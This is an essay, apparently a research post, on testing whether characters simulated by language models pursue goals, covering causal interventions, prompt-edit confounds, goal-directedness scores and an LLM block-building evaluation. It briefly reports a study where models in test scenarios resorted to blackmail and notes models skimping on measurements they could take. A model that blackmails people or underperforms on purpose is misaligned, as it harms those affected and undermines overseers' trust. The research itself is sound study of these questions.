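A similar change can show what the courier wants. If he learns that he will be paid whether or not the parcel arrives, and he still switches to the ferry, he isn't doing it only for the money.

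The storm in the bulletin responds to warm water, which is a cause of its track, just as a marble responds to the slope it is on. The storm does not respond to the town, which affects only the track's consequences. By this test, the storm is not an agent.

In the disaster story, the same storm does turn towards the town. A careless experimenter whose graph contained only the storm and the town would conclude that the storm had decided to hit it. Kenton and colleagues explain this kind of mistake with a thermometer built from a designer's blueprint. A graph of the blueprint, the thermometer and its correct readings shows the blueprint as the decision, but if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer shows up as a decision aimed at correct readings. Likewise, if the graph leaves out the plot, the storm appears to decide a path that the plot determines.

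The implied author is a better candidate than the storm, and the experimenter can test this by changing the prompt so that the storm goes safely out to sea. If the cracked dam bursts instead, whatever is adapting controls more than the weather. Even a vengeful storm, like those in some fantasy novels, could act only through wind and water. But a simple rule that disaster stories end in disaster would also predict the dam's collapse, so the test distinguishes the author from the storm better than from the genre.

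The method has trouble when two candidates want the same thing. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a human and a robot that share a goal, it wrongly merges them into one agent. In a cheerful children's book, the courier and the implied author may both want the parcel delivered, and the experiment could not distinguish them. The disaster story is easier because the engineer wants the town to stay dry and the implied author does not. Treating several characters as one agent may sometimes be right, as with the town council. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the causal approach to groups whose joint actions make sense as the pursuit of a goal.

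### Why editing a prompt is not an intervention on the storm

Adding a town to the prompt may change more than what is in the storm's path, because weather offices write more bulletins about storms that threaten towns, and a language model learns from those bulletins. All of these comparisons assume that nothing else changes.

Suppose that 30% of the storms off a certain coast come ashore in any given bay, whether or not anyone lives there. The weather office issues a bulletin for 90% of the storms that are going to hit a bay with a town in it, and for 20% of all other storms. Among bulletins about a bay with a town, the share in which the storm hits the bay is

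(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

In bulletins about an empty bay, the storm enters the bay 30% of the time. A model that had learned these bulletins perfectly would send the storm into the bay about twice as often when the prompt mentioned a town. The storm would seem to be steering for the town, although towns don't affect where real storms go. The invented counts for the bulletin, 30 and 31, made the method look more reliable than it is.

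The probability of a track given that a bulletin mentions a town, P(track | town), differs from the probability of that track if someone put a town there and left the weather alone, P(track | do(town)). In the example, they are 66% and 30% for a track into the bay. We need the second to find out whether the storm responds to the town, but a model trained on bulletins gives us the first.

Editing a prompt is an intervention on the process that generates text, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) treats it as one. But the edit sets only the words, and the model has to infer the storm from them. Typing "town" therefore gives the model new evidence about everything it has to infer, including the storm.

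### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out what goes wrong when a predictor mistakes an intervention for evidence. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that whoever opens a box finds a prize.

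When the model then has to play, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box contains the prize, but half the time it gets the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

If θ is the location of the prize, a is the box opened and o is what turns up inside, the two predictions are:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

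P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

Both sums run over the possible locations and differ only in the last factor. In the first line, the choice of box is a clue to where the prize is, as it was when the expert chose. In the second, it isn't a clue, because whoever chose the box didn't know where the prize was. For the prize, the first line gives 1 and the second gives ½.

An experimenter who adds a town to a bulletin is in the same position as the model choosing a box, since the experimenter does not know where the storm is heading. Adding the town should therefore not change the model's beliefs about the storm, but a model that treats it as part of an ordinary bulletin will revise them. This is the same mistake as in the box example, although the misleading clue there comes from the expert's knowledge and here from the weather office's selection of towns.

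Ortega and colleagues were mainly worried that a model would treat its own actions as evidence about the world, and the same problem affects the courier. Suppose that the prompt doesn't mention a ferry and the model has the courier run to the pier. Couriers in stories usually know their way around, so his running there is evidence that a ferry is about to leave, and the model adds one. He looks resourceful, but the model has changed the setting to fit what he did. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that guesses at random that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, then treats its own guess as evidence and keeps naming Maxwell as the author.

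A model that treats its own earlier actions as evidence can produce a character who seems determined but doesn't respond to results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling game with five levers, in which an imperfect expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time. Programs then imitated the expert without knowing which lever was best. In two of the three runs shown in the paper, a program that treated its own earlier pulls as evidence of which lever was best mostly stuck to a wrong one. Programs that treated their pulls as interventions tried more levers at first, and by the end of all three runs they were mostly pulling the best one.

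Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem that makes simulated agents too cautious. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds win for certain, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. A player who knows this should choose diamonds throughout. But suppose a model has learned from players who chose at random. Among the winners, only a third started with a diamond, because most players who did so later chose a heart and lost. If we ask the model to play like a winner, it will start with a heart two times out of three.

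A simulated courier might avoid a route with three tight connections because most couriers in the training documents would have missed one. If he didn't switch to that route, he would look less like an agent in the test, even if the model represents him as wanting to deliver the parcel.

Further training can reduce both problems. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then correcting it towards what an informed expert would have done. Douglas and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its own actions also helps, and note that the training that turns base models into assistants has a similar structure. Such training doesn't remove the problem of the experimenter's edits, since the town is still a clue about the storm.

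### How much a small edit can change

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, and varied the price from zero to twice the usual amount. As the price rose, so did the model's answers about what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost, and how many days remained before the product expired. An experimenter who changes a real price tag doesn't change any of those things.

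The simulated customers' demand was also implausible. It rose and then fell as the price increased, whereas demand in a survey of about 1,000 Americans only fell. Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt was ambiguous. It could be read as a question about what customers do when someone sets the price at $5, or about what they do in a shop where the price happens to be $5. The answers differ, so no model, however good, can get both right from the same prompt.

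People make similar inferences. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that describing an imaginary country as a democracy changed people's beliefs about where it was. But a human participant and the room they are sitting in exist before the experiment starts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that changing the treatment can lead a language model to reconstruct the whole scenario.

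### Better experiments

The simplest remedy is to put more in the prompt. If the bulletin already gives the storm's position, heading and surrounding winds, the town adds less information about the storm. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect the gap between the two predictions to be small when the observations provide a lot of information about the hidden facts.

However, extra detail can distort behaviour. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing product, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it if it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive. Adding facts about the customers' personalities and finances made the predictions more accurate at first, then less accurate.

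Another option is to tell the model about the experiment. Gui and Toubia told it that the price had been drawn at random from a given range. The error in predicted purchases fell for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. The new prompt also asked the model to be an expert predicting a customer's behaviour rather than to be the customer, so the statement about randomness may not account for all of the improvement.

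A bulletin could similarly explain that a computer placed the towns at random after the forecasters had finished. I would be wary of doing this with the disaster story, because saying that the plot is part of an experiment could easily change what the implied author is trying to do.

Any experiment of this kind also needs a control edit, which rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning had the same effect 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations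 from their biographies, which shows that it can detect a real effect.

As controls for the storm example, the experimenter could reword the bulletin in one version and add a sandbank in another. If the town changes the storm's track no more than those edits do, its effect needs no separate explanation. If the town changes the track more, selection in the training documents could still be the reason.

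Continuations of the same prompt also differ by chance. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to estimate how the same run would have gone with a change. Roughly, the experimenter reuses the random numbers that picked the tokens the first time. This makes small effects easier to see, but the model will still use the town as a clue.

The most thorough solution is to keep the world outside the model. An ordinary program can store the street plan, the state of the bridge and the ferry timetable, and tell the model only what the courier sees. Closing the bridge in the program then can't also cancel the ferry or change the customer's address. *CivWorldBench* (2026) works this way to test how well language models predict games between simulated civilisations. It edits a saved state of the game, lets the game continue, and compares the result with an unedited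 rerun and with placebo edits.

This works for the courier but not for the storm, because if a program moves the storm, the experiment no longer tests a storm that the model is simulating. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) describes a compromise in which the experimenter decides which variables may depend on which, and the model generates the values. An experimenter could build the courier's city this way. But if the experimenter doesn't let the storm's track depend on the town, the experiment can't test whether the model would make the storm respond to the town.

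It may be safer to change the stakes and leave the scene alone. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of writing tasks that were identical except for what would happen if the work succeeded, such as how many lives it would save in a particular country. Judges who couldn't see the stakes compared the results. The paper reports a gap between the outcomes models prefer and how they behave. An experimenter could do the same with the courier by putting urgent medicine in the parcel in one version and a furniture catalogue in the other. The streets would stay the same, though a story about medicine is still a slightly different kind of story.

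A further problem with changing a story halfway through is that the model may ignore the inserted text. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied the reasoning models wrote in scenarios where they could resort to blackmail. Inserting sentences that the researchers wrote or took from elsewhere had little effect, and the models often ignored them or quickly wrote over them. When the researchers instead had the model write a step again, the new sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail entirely.

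So if the courier ignores an inserted sentence about the bridge, the reason may only be that the sentence didn't fit the story. The experimenter could instead resample until the model writes the closure without an inserted sentence, but this brings back the selection problem, because stories in which bridges close unprompted probably contain more floods, police chases and unlucky couriers than other stories.

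### Can a character adapt if the model has stopped learning?

A language model normally doesn't learn while it writes a story, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a context into probabilities, stay fixed after training. Since Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a finished policy as an agent, their definition might seem to exclude every simulated character.

I don't think it does. Ortega and colleagues explain that a network with memory, trained on many different tasks, can adapt while its weights stay fixed. It adapts through its memory, which for a language model is the context. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay from the same line of research, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues include the simulacra of language models in their list of agents and note that people can teach language models things in the prompt.

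The apparent conflict comes from using the word "policy" for two different rules. The model's rule for turning any context into the next token stays fixed throughout the story, while the courier's rule for choosing a route can change between Monday and Tuesday. In janus's comparison with physics, a person changes when they learn that a bridge has closed, but the laws of nature stay the same.

An experimenter can repeat the mouse experiment within a single prompt. The story could describe five mornings on which the courier crosses the bridge and arrives late because of roadworks. If he takes the ferry on the sixth, he has adapted to a lasting change in what his action does, as the mouse did. The experimenter could also tell him about the roadworks directly. Kenton and colleagues consider it an advantage of testing humans that experimenters can tell them about such changes in ordinary language.

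Someone might object that this makes adaptation too easy. A thermostat also has one fixed rule and responds to what it senses. If we added a second sensor to detect whether the switch controls a heater or a cooler, and reversed the rule accordingly, the thermostat would adapt to the change that the original couldn't handle.

I would accept that it had become slightly more like an agent. It can handle one change its designer foresaw, whereas a person can handle many that nobody foresaw. MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. They also distinguish adapting over evolutionary time from adapting through experience, planning or learning from others.

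The useful test for a simulated character is a change that the training documents are unlikely to have covered. A closed bridge is a poor choice because human authors have already described how couriers deal with one. The prompt could instead describe a city where a bridge carries traffic only while its lamp is red, and where the ferry sails early if passengers arrive with an odd number of parcels. A courier who buys a second parcel so that the ferry won't leave before he reaches it can't be following a stock scene about ferries.

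## Does assuming a goal help to predict the text?

If we know that a courier wants to get a parcel across the river by noon, we can predict his next move better than if we know only where he is standing. Under Dennett's intentional stance, that predictive success justifies saying that he has a goal. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have tried to measure it. They designed their measures mostly for mice in mazes and game-playing programs, so the measures need some adapting before they fit a character in a story.

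### Scoring a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Suppose a courier chooses between a bridge and a ferry every morning. On half the mornings only the bridge will get him there on time, and on the other half only the ferry will. He always knows which one it is.

We start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much we suppose the courier wants it. An on-time delivery gets 1 and a late one gets −1.

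We then work out how someone with that goal would behave. Couriers make mistakes, so a single perfect policy would be a poor guide. Instead, we build a family of policies that succeed more or less often. For each level of success, we take the policy with the most entropy, which means the one that is as random as it can be while still succeeding that often. This keeps out extra assumptions, such as a fondness for boats. For a single choice, each policy in the family has the form

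P(route) = exp(β × U(route)) / Σ exp(β × U(r))

where U(route) is the utility we expect from that route and the sum runs over every available route r. The number β stands for how consistently the policy pursues the goal. At zero the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the better route becomes almost certain.

Finally, we find the policy in the family that best predicts what the courier does, and measure its predictive gain over a uniform guess, which gives all n routes the same probability:

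score = max over β of the average of [log₂ P(route taken) − log₂ (1/n)]

Suppose the courier takes the better route on 90% of mornings. The best-fitting policy has a β of about 1.10, which gives the better route a probability of 0.9. A uniform guess between two routes leaves one bit of uncertainty each morning, as much as a coin toss. The best-fitting policy leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

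so the courier scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If he never made a mistake, he would score a full bit. The score also works as a measure of evidence. After ten mornings, 5.31 bits favour the goal over coin-tossing by about 40 to 1.

A courier who takes the bridge every morning is completely predictable but scores 0, because his choice is unrelated to whether the parcel arrives on time and no policy in the family can favor the bridge for its own sake.

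### What the score can and can't pick up

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that doubling every utility, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the goal-directedness score unchanged. The score is 0 for purely random choices and reaches its maximum when the policy is the only optimal one. The maximum grows with the number of choices, so a long story about a courier can score higher than a short story about an equally determined courier.

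The score is also 0 whenever the choices can't affect the outcome, so it misses goals that can't be achieved, like that of the cat waiting at an empty mousehole. If the customer has secretly moved away, no route leads to a delivery, and a courier who spends all morning trying to make one still scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a similar complaint in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* about a mouse searching a maze with no cheese in it, since nothing distinguishes its search from wandering. An experimenter can avoid this problem by scoring the courier across many mornings, with the customer at home on most of them.

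A policy that works against a goal can score as high as one that serves it. A courier who picks the worse route on 90% of mornings also gets 0.531 bits, because the score measures how unlikely his results are to occur by chance. The researchers suggest adding a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

The score can't distinguish means from ends either. If the courier's choices affect the customer's mood only through whether the parcel arrives, he must score at least as high for the parcel's arrival as for the customer's mood, even if he cares only about the mood. Kenton and colleagues' causal test for whether something is valued for its own sake can distinguish the two.

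The researchers tested the score on a grid of forty squares, where a simulated walker had to cross from one corner to another while wind pushed it towards a cliff. When the walker moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 nats for the task's own reward (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It scored 0.20 nats when it moved at random 50% of the time, and almost zero at 90%.

A second experiment made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 nats with one square to 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of aiming at it, because many policies that aren't aiming at it will reach it anyway. But when a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the walker, the score stayed between 32 and 36 nats. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described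 it better than the official one. For the same reason, "wants to get across the river" could score poorly for a character in a story while "wants to reach the third-floor flat" scores well.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Searching for a goal is useful when nobody knows what a character wants, but any behaviour maximises some utility function (the triviality problem). A courier who spends the day sitting on a wall, like the marble in the bowl, perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what he did.

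*Measuring Goal-Directedness* leaves actions out of the utility function to avoid treating whatever a system does as its goal. A courier who always takes the bridge scores a full bit if his route counts as an outcome, because he can be described as wanting to be on the bridge, but he scores 0 if only the time of delivery counts. Another approach is to penalise complicated utility functions, since a list of everything he did takes longer to write down than "deliver the parcel".

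A language model's actions are the tokens it produces, so a utility function over its text is a utility function over its actions. The researchers therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A character such as the courier is easier to score, because some sentences describe what he does and others describe what happens as a result. The outcomes still have to be coarse. A utility function over his position at every minute would again be scoring his actions, since his positions are a record of his moves.

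If we leave out the actions, we also assume that we know what the courier believes. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an observer who has to attribute goals and beliefs together. The observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, and looks for an imaginary environment, with its own condition for success, in which those responses would be the best possible. They show that every deterministic behaviour is the single best one in some such environment. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

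The trick is to imagine a world where the system can't succeed if it does anything other than what it actually does. The courier on the wall then has a utility function that depends only on delivering the parcel, not on his actions, but he believes the parcel will never arrive if he gets down.

McGregor and colleagues consider this a challenge for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. They suspect that such an attribution would rarely if ever be useful, but admit that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. They think the limits on what real agents can remember and work out may provide the answer.

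They also show that behaviour which involves chance can't be the single best behaviour for any goal, because if it is optimal, each of the fixed behaviours it mixes would do equally well. So strictly, no goal explains why a courier takes the better route nine times out of ten. To explain that, we have to allow for mistakes, as the family of policies does.

Even if we know a system's goal, we can misread its beliefs. In one framework, a system tries to succeed at least once, so it should act as though it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose a courier has two copies of a letter and two doors to choose from, and he puts the first copy through the door he is 90% sure is right. He should put the second through the other door, because if the first door was right, nothing he does now matters. An observer who assumed that each letter goes to the likelier door would conclude that the courier had changed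 his mind.

### The falling stone

Suppose a stone could move in any of four directions but always moves down. Assuming that it wants to be near the ground predicts its movement two bits per step better than a uniform guess. But a uniform guess is a weak baseline, because any regular behaviour can be predicted better than that. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that the supposed desire doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola rather than some other curve, while Newton's laws predict the curve directly.

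Stories contain many regularities that are unrelated to anyone's goal. Suppose that the rule "people in stories who find a bridge closed take the ferry" predicts 85% of a courier's choices, while the goal of delivering on time predicts 90%. By the same calculation as before, the rule gains 0.390 bits per choice over a uniform guess and the goal gains 0.531, so the goal adds only 0.141 bits to the rule. Over twenty choices, the evidence favours the goal over the rule by about 7 to 1, whereas it favours the goal over a uniform guess by more than 1,500 to 1.

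In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) call random behaviour a poor baseline for highly coherent policies because the two are too easy to tell apart. They propose a series of closer baselines, each slightly more purposeful than the last. For generated text, the most important baseline is probably the stock scene.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues build the rival explanation into the measure. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Any system can have both descriptions, so they ask which one makes its behaviour more probable. If the two start with equal chances, Bayes' rule gives

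P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a list of possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over a list of possible devices. In the general version, shorter descriptions get more weight. The agents are allowed some mistakes.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near twenty degrees" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent. "It wants to win" is short, whereas a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers.

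They tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing four balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal, and the possible devices reacted only to the square ahead and their own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device description by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favored the agent description by over 900 to 1. They still favored the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

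When a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the method at first classified it as a device. Once the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the method classified it as an agent. This matters for fiction, where characters often change their minds. But the method only compares the two descriptions, so it can favour one even when both are bad. It gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device.

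### A terminal that picks a server

To see how the comparison could work on text, suppose a language model simulates a terminal session in which a program downloads ten files. The main server never responds, so the program has to choose one of two backup servers for each file. The agent hypothesis is that the program has the goal of getting each file as soon as possible, so it will pick the faster server. The device hypothesis is that it picks whichever server comes first in its settings. To allow for slips, each hypothesis gives the choice it predicts a probability of 0.95 and the other choice 0.05.

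In the first session, the settings always list the faster server first, and the terminal picks it all ten times. Under both hypotheses, the probability of this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the probability that the terminal is an agent stays at one half. If the same ten choices were compared with a uniform guess instead, they would get the highest possible score for wanting speed.

The experimenter now changes the settings so that the slower server comes first for four of the files. The terminal still takes the first server every time:

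D = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A = 0.95⁶ × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0000046

P(agent | behaviour) ≈ 0.0000077, or about 1 in 130,000

Each choice that the hypotheses predict differently multiplies the odds by 19, while the other six don't change them. An experimenter should therefore look for situations in which the goal and the stock response would lead to different choices, but needn't collect many.

If the terminal had picked the faster server all ten times, the agent hypothesis would have led by the same margin. But a programmer can easily write "use the fastest server" as a fixed rule. If we add that rule to the list of devices and give both rules equal weight, D rises to about 0.30, and the agent hypothesis leads by only 2 to 1. The result always depends on which devices are on the list. Orseau and colleagues note that if the list contains every possible program, some of them will compute the best move for any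 goal. The length of the program needed to describe such a planner then limits the agent hypothesis's lead. They suggest giving less weight to devices that need a lot of computing time, such as those that contain a planner.

### Scoring without naming the goal

To avoid listing goals one by one, Xu and Rivera compare two methods of producing a policy. The first picks every action at random. The second generates random rewards and finds a policy that does well at collecting them. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to have come from the second method than the first. They train a classifier on examples of both to estimate the probability p that a policy came from the second method, and the policy's score is p / (1 − p).

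They also try sparse rewards, which are given for only a few places or moves. Such rewards should favour policies that look far ahead, and they exclude some of the contrived goals that cause the triviality problem.

In worlds with ten possible states, the best clue was whether a policy stayed put, which policies that came from rewards did less often. The results from a taxi-driving game were less encouraging. When the researchers changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated the policies about as goal-directed as before.

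In their language model experiment, they trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, using feedback on every token in some versions and on one or ten random tokens in others. A classifier could tell the versions apart from their internal activity, even when it had been trained on a different set of problems. The experiment didn't involve characters, so it shows something about how the network was trained but leaves open whether any character in the network's stories wants anything.

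To apply the idea to fiction, an experimenter could prompt a model to write about hundreds of couriers with various goals and hundreds who follow a routine, then train a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their choices. The classifier would have to see only the choices, because otherwise it might rely on words like "determined" that the model uses to describe characters with goals.

### The same record, different futures

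A high score doesn't guarantee that we can predict what the courier will do somewhere new. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works on ordinary patients. The paper asks what the AI will choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level.

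Two sets of beliefs that the AI might hold fit everything an observer has seen. According to the first, treatment 1 will help 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 will help 20%. According to the second, treatment 1 will help 40% and treatment 0 will help 80%. The AI has the same goal and record in both cases, but it will make opposite choices.

Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can at least rule out one of an AI's choices in a new setting. Their main results assume that the observer can measure what the AI is trying to achieve, that the AI does what it thinks best, and that its beliefs are accurate in the familiar setting. Observing the AI in several settings narrows the possibilities. If the observer doesn't know the goal and can't assume that it is related to anything measurable, they can't conclude anything about what the AI will do in a new setting.

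Two couriers who make the same choices on every clear morning may differ in fog, because only one of them believes the ferry will run. In fiction, an experimenter can control this by writing the belief into the prompt. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that a score describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured. The researchers suggest that measuring how behaviour responds to interventions may help to separate real goals from ones that merely happened to fit. For a courier, that would mean calculating the score before and after a bridge closes and checking whether the same utility function still predicts his choices.

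### What scoring a story would take

None of these works scored a character, a storm or a terminal in text that a language model had written.

| Work | What it would need from a generated story | What its authors tried |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Goal-Directedness* | Separate lists of choices and outcomes, and a way to find out where other choices would have led | A small grid world |
| Orseau and colleagues | Goals and fixed rules that each give a probability to every choice | Paths through a small grid |
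| McGregor and colleagues | The character's response to every possible series of events | Theory only |
| Xu and Rivera | Many characters with and without goals, to train a classifier | Small decision problems, a taxi game and a language model's internal activity |
| Bellot and colleagues | A known goal, and the character's choices in several settings | Theory with a medical example |

The first row is easier to satisfy than it looks. An ordinary program that stores the map and the timetables, as in the better courier experiments, can also work out what would have happened on the other route. Someone then has to read each continuation and record which route the courier took.

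Listing the possible routes is harder, because the list affects the score. Suppose the experimenter adds "swim" and "go home" to the list. The courier never does either and still takes the better route 90% of the time, but his score rises from 0.531 to about 1.37 bits because a uniform guess among four options predicts his choice less well than one between two.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. They also ask how specific a goal should be. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just relief from hunger. On an ordinary day, a courier who wants the parcel delivered makes the same choices as one who wants to get paid, so both goals get the same score.

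A single score, such as "the courier has 0.53 bits of goal-directedness", means little without the list of routes, the outcomes and the baseline. Comparisons are more reliable. If two prompts use the same city and the same list, and the courier scores much higher in one, the list can't explain the difference. The earlier test, in which the courier gets paid whatever happens, can also distinguish the two goals.

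Rajcic and Søgaard also raise an objection that matters more for fiction. The measures usually treat everything around the agent as passive. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when two mice each respond to what the other will do. In a story, the implied author can respond to everything the courier does, for example by making the ferry break down because the courier chose it.

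It is also unclear which rival explanation the goal should be compared with. When a program draws a story directly from a model's probabilities, no hypothesis about the courier can predict the text better, on average, than the model itself. A goal can at best come close to the model's accuracy, but it takes far fewer words to state. Using the whole network as the rival would be unfair, because the network also generates text about storms and terminals, and any goal would look simple next to its billions of numbers. A fairer rival is a short rule about what people in such scenes usually do. The experimenter could get one from the same model by removing the parcel from the prompt and counting how often people with no errand still run for the ferry.

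## How well do simulated agents pursue the goals they are given?

Suppose two couriers each take the better route on 90% of mornings. On the other mornings, one misreads the timetable and the other doesn't look at it. They get the same predictive score, but only the second is half-hearted about the delivery. To tell them apart, we need to know how well each reads a timetable when he has nothing else to do.

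*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to achieve the goal in its prompt. The agent in the experiments is the character who carries out the task in the text. An ordinary program keeps track of the surroundings, as in the better versions of the courier experiment.

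### Separating effort from ability

Their score is

GD = (actual − random) / (best − random)

where "actual" is the average result the model gets, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "best" is the average result the model would get if it made full use of its own abilities.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 12 cm on average. Given how accurately the model can measure blocks, it ought to manage 18 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is

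GD = (16.5 − 12) / (18 − 12) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The score compares the model's result with its own ability, so the model isn't penalized for falling short of the 18.5 cm that a builder with perfect measurements might have reached. A score of 1 means the model used its ability fully, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what it could do.

The same formula distinguishes the two couriers, who both succeed 90% of the time. With two routes, random choice succeeds half the time. If a courier reads timetables correctly 90% of the time when tested on that alone, his score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1. If he reads them perfectly, his score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, and something other than ability must explain his mistakes.

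### Building towers

In the block world that Everitt and colleagues use, the model writes an action, such as picking up or measuring a block, and the program returns the result. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. A measurement is typically off by a tenth of the block's height, but the model can take any number of measurements and average them. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, the average of four by 0.4 cm, and the average of sixteen by 0.2 cm.

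One task is to build the tallest two-block tower. In another, the program gives the heights and the model has to work out how to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third version, the model also has to build those towers. The program swaps about one action in five for a random one, and one time in five it adds a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. In the hardest version, the model also has to measure the blocks itself.

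To estimate a model's ability, Everitt and colleagues test it on each part of a task separately. For the two-block tower, they ask it to find the height of a single block and measure its errors. They then simulate adding errors of that size to the true heights of all the blocks, picking the two that look tallest, and recording their true combined height. The average of that height over 10,000 repetitions is the "best" in the formula.

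In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but couldn't evaluate them systematically because these models often made up the program's replies as well as writing the builder's actions.

Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that required measuring was small enough that it could be due to chance. The shortfall in the other models showed in how rarely they measured. Every model took fewer readings per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when finding a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued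 without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block was that tall.

Longer texts can make models less accurate, but length doesn't fully explain the result. Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models still generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves.

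The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Encouragement made some difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But a model could also take a prompt containing "why bother" as a request to play someone lazy.

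The score depends on the assumption that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If a model were equally careless on both, the researchers would underestimate its ability and give it a score near 1. The models may also have other goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops after one reading could be pursuing that goal effectively.

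Thomas Kwa, in online notes headed *GDM paper* (for Google DeepMind, where Everitt works), objects that the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into parts, and only if someone can calculate from the parts how well the whole should go. Building a tower of blocks meets those conditions. A courier's day doesn't, because nobody could calculate how late he will be from separate tests of his map-reading, patience and other abilities. Everitt and colleagues hope that a model's score on tasks that do split up will help predict its behaviour on other tasks. The stable ordering of the models supports this hope, although every task involved the same kind of blocks.

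Kwa also points out that the two best models already scored above 95%, so the test can hardly show whether later models are more goal-directed. The scores are for models from early 2025, and later ones may behave quite differently.

When we judge how well a character in a story pursues a goal, it is unclear whether to measure the character's ability or the model's. A model may know the ferry timetable and still write a courier who can't read one. If we tested the model on timetables, we would mistake the courier's inability for a lack of effort. We would have to test the courier instead, by writing a scene in which he only has to read the timetable, and assume that his abilities stay the same in the next scene.

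### Drifting away from a goal

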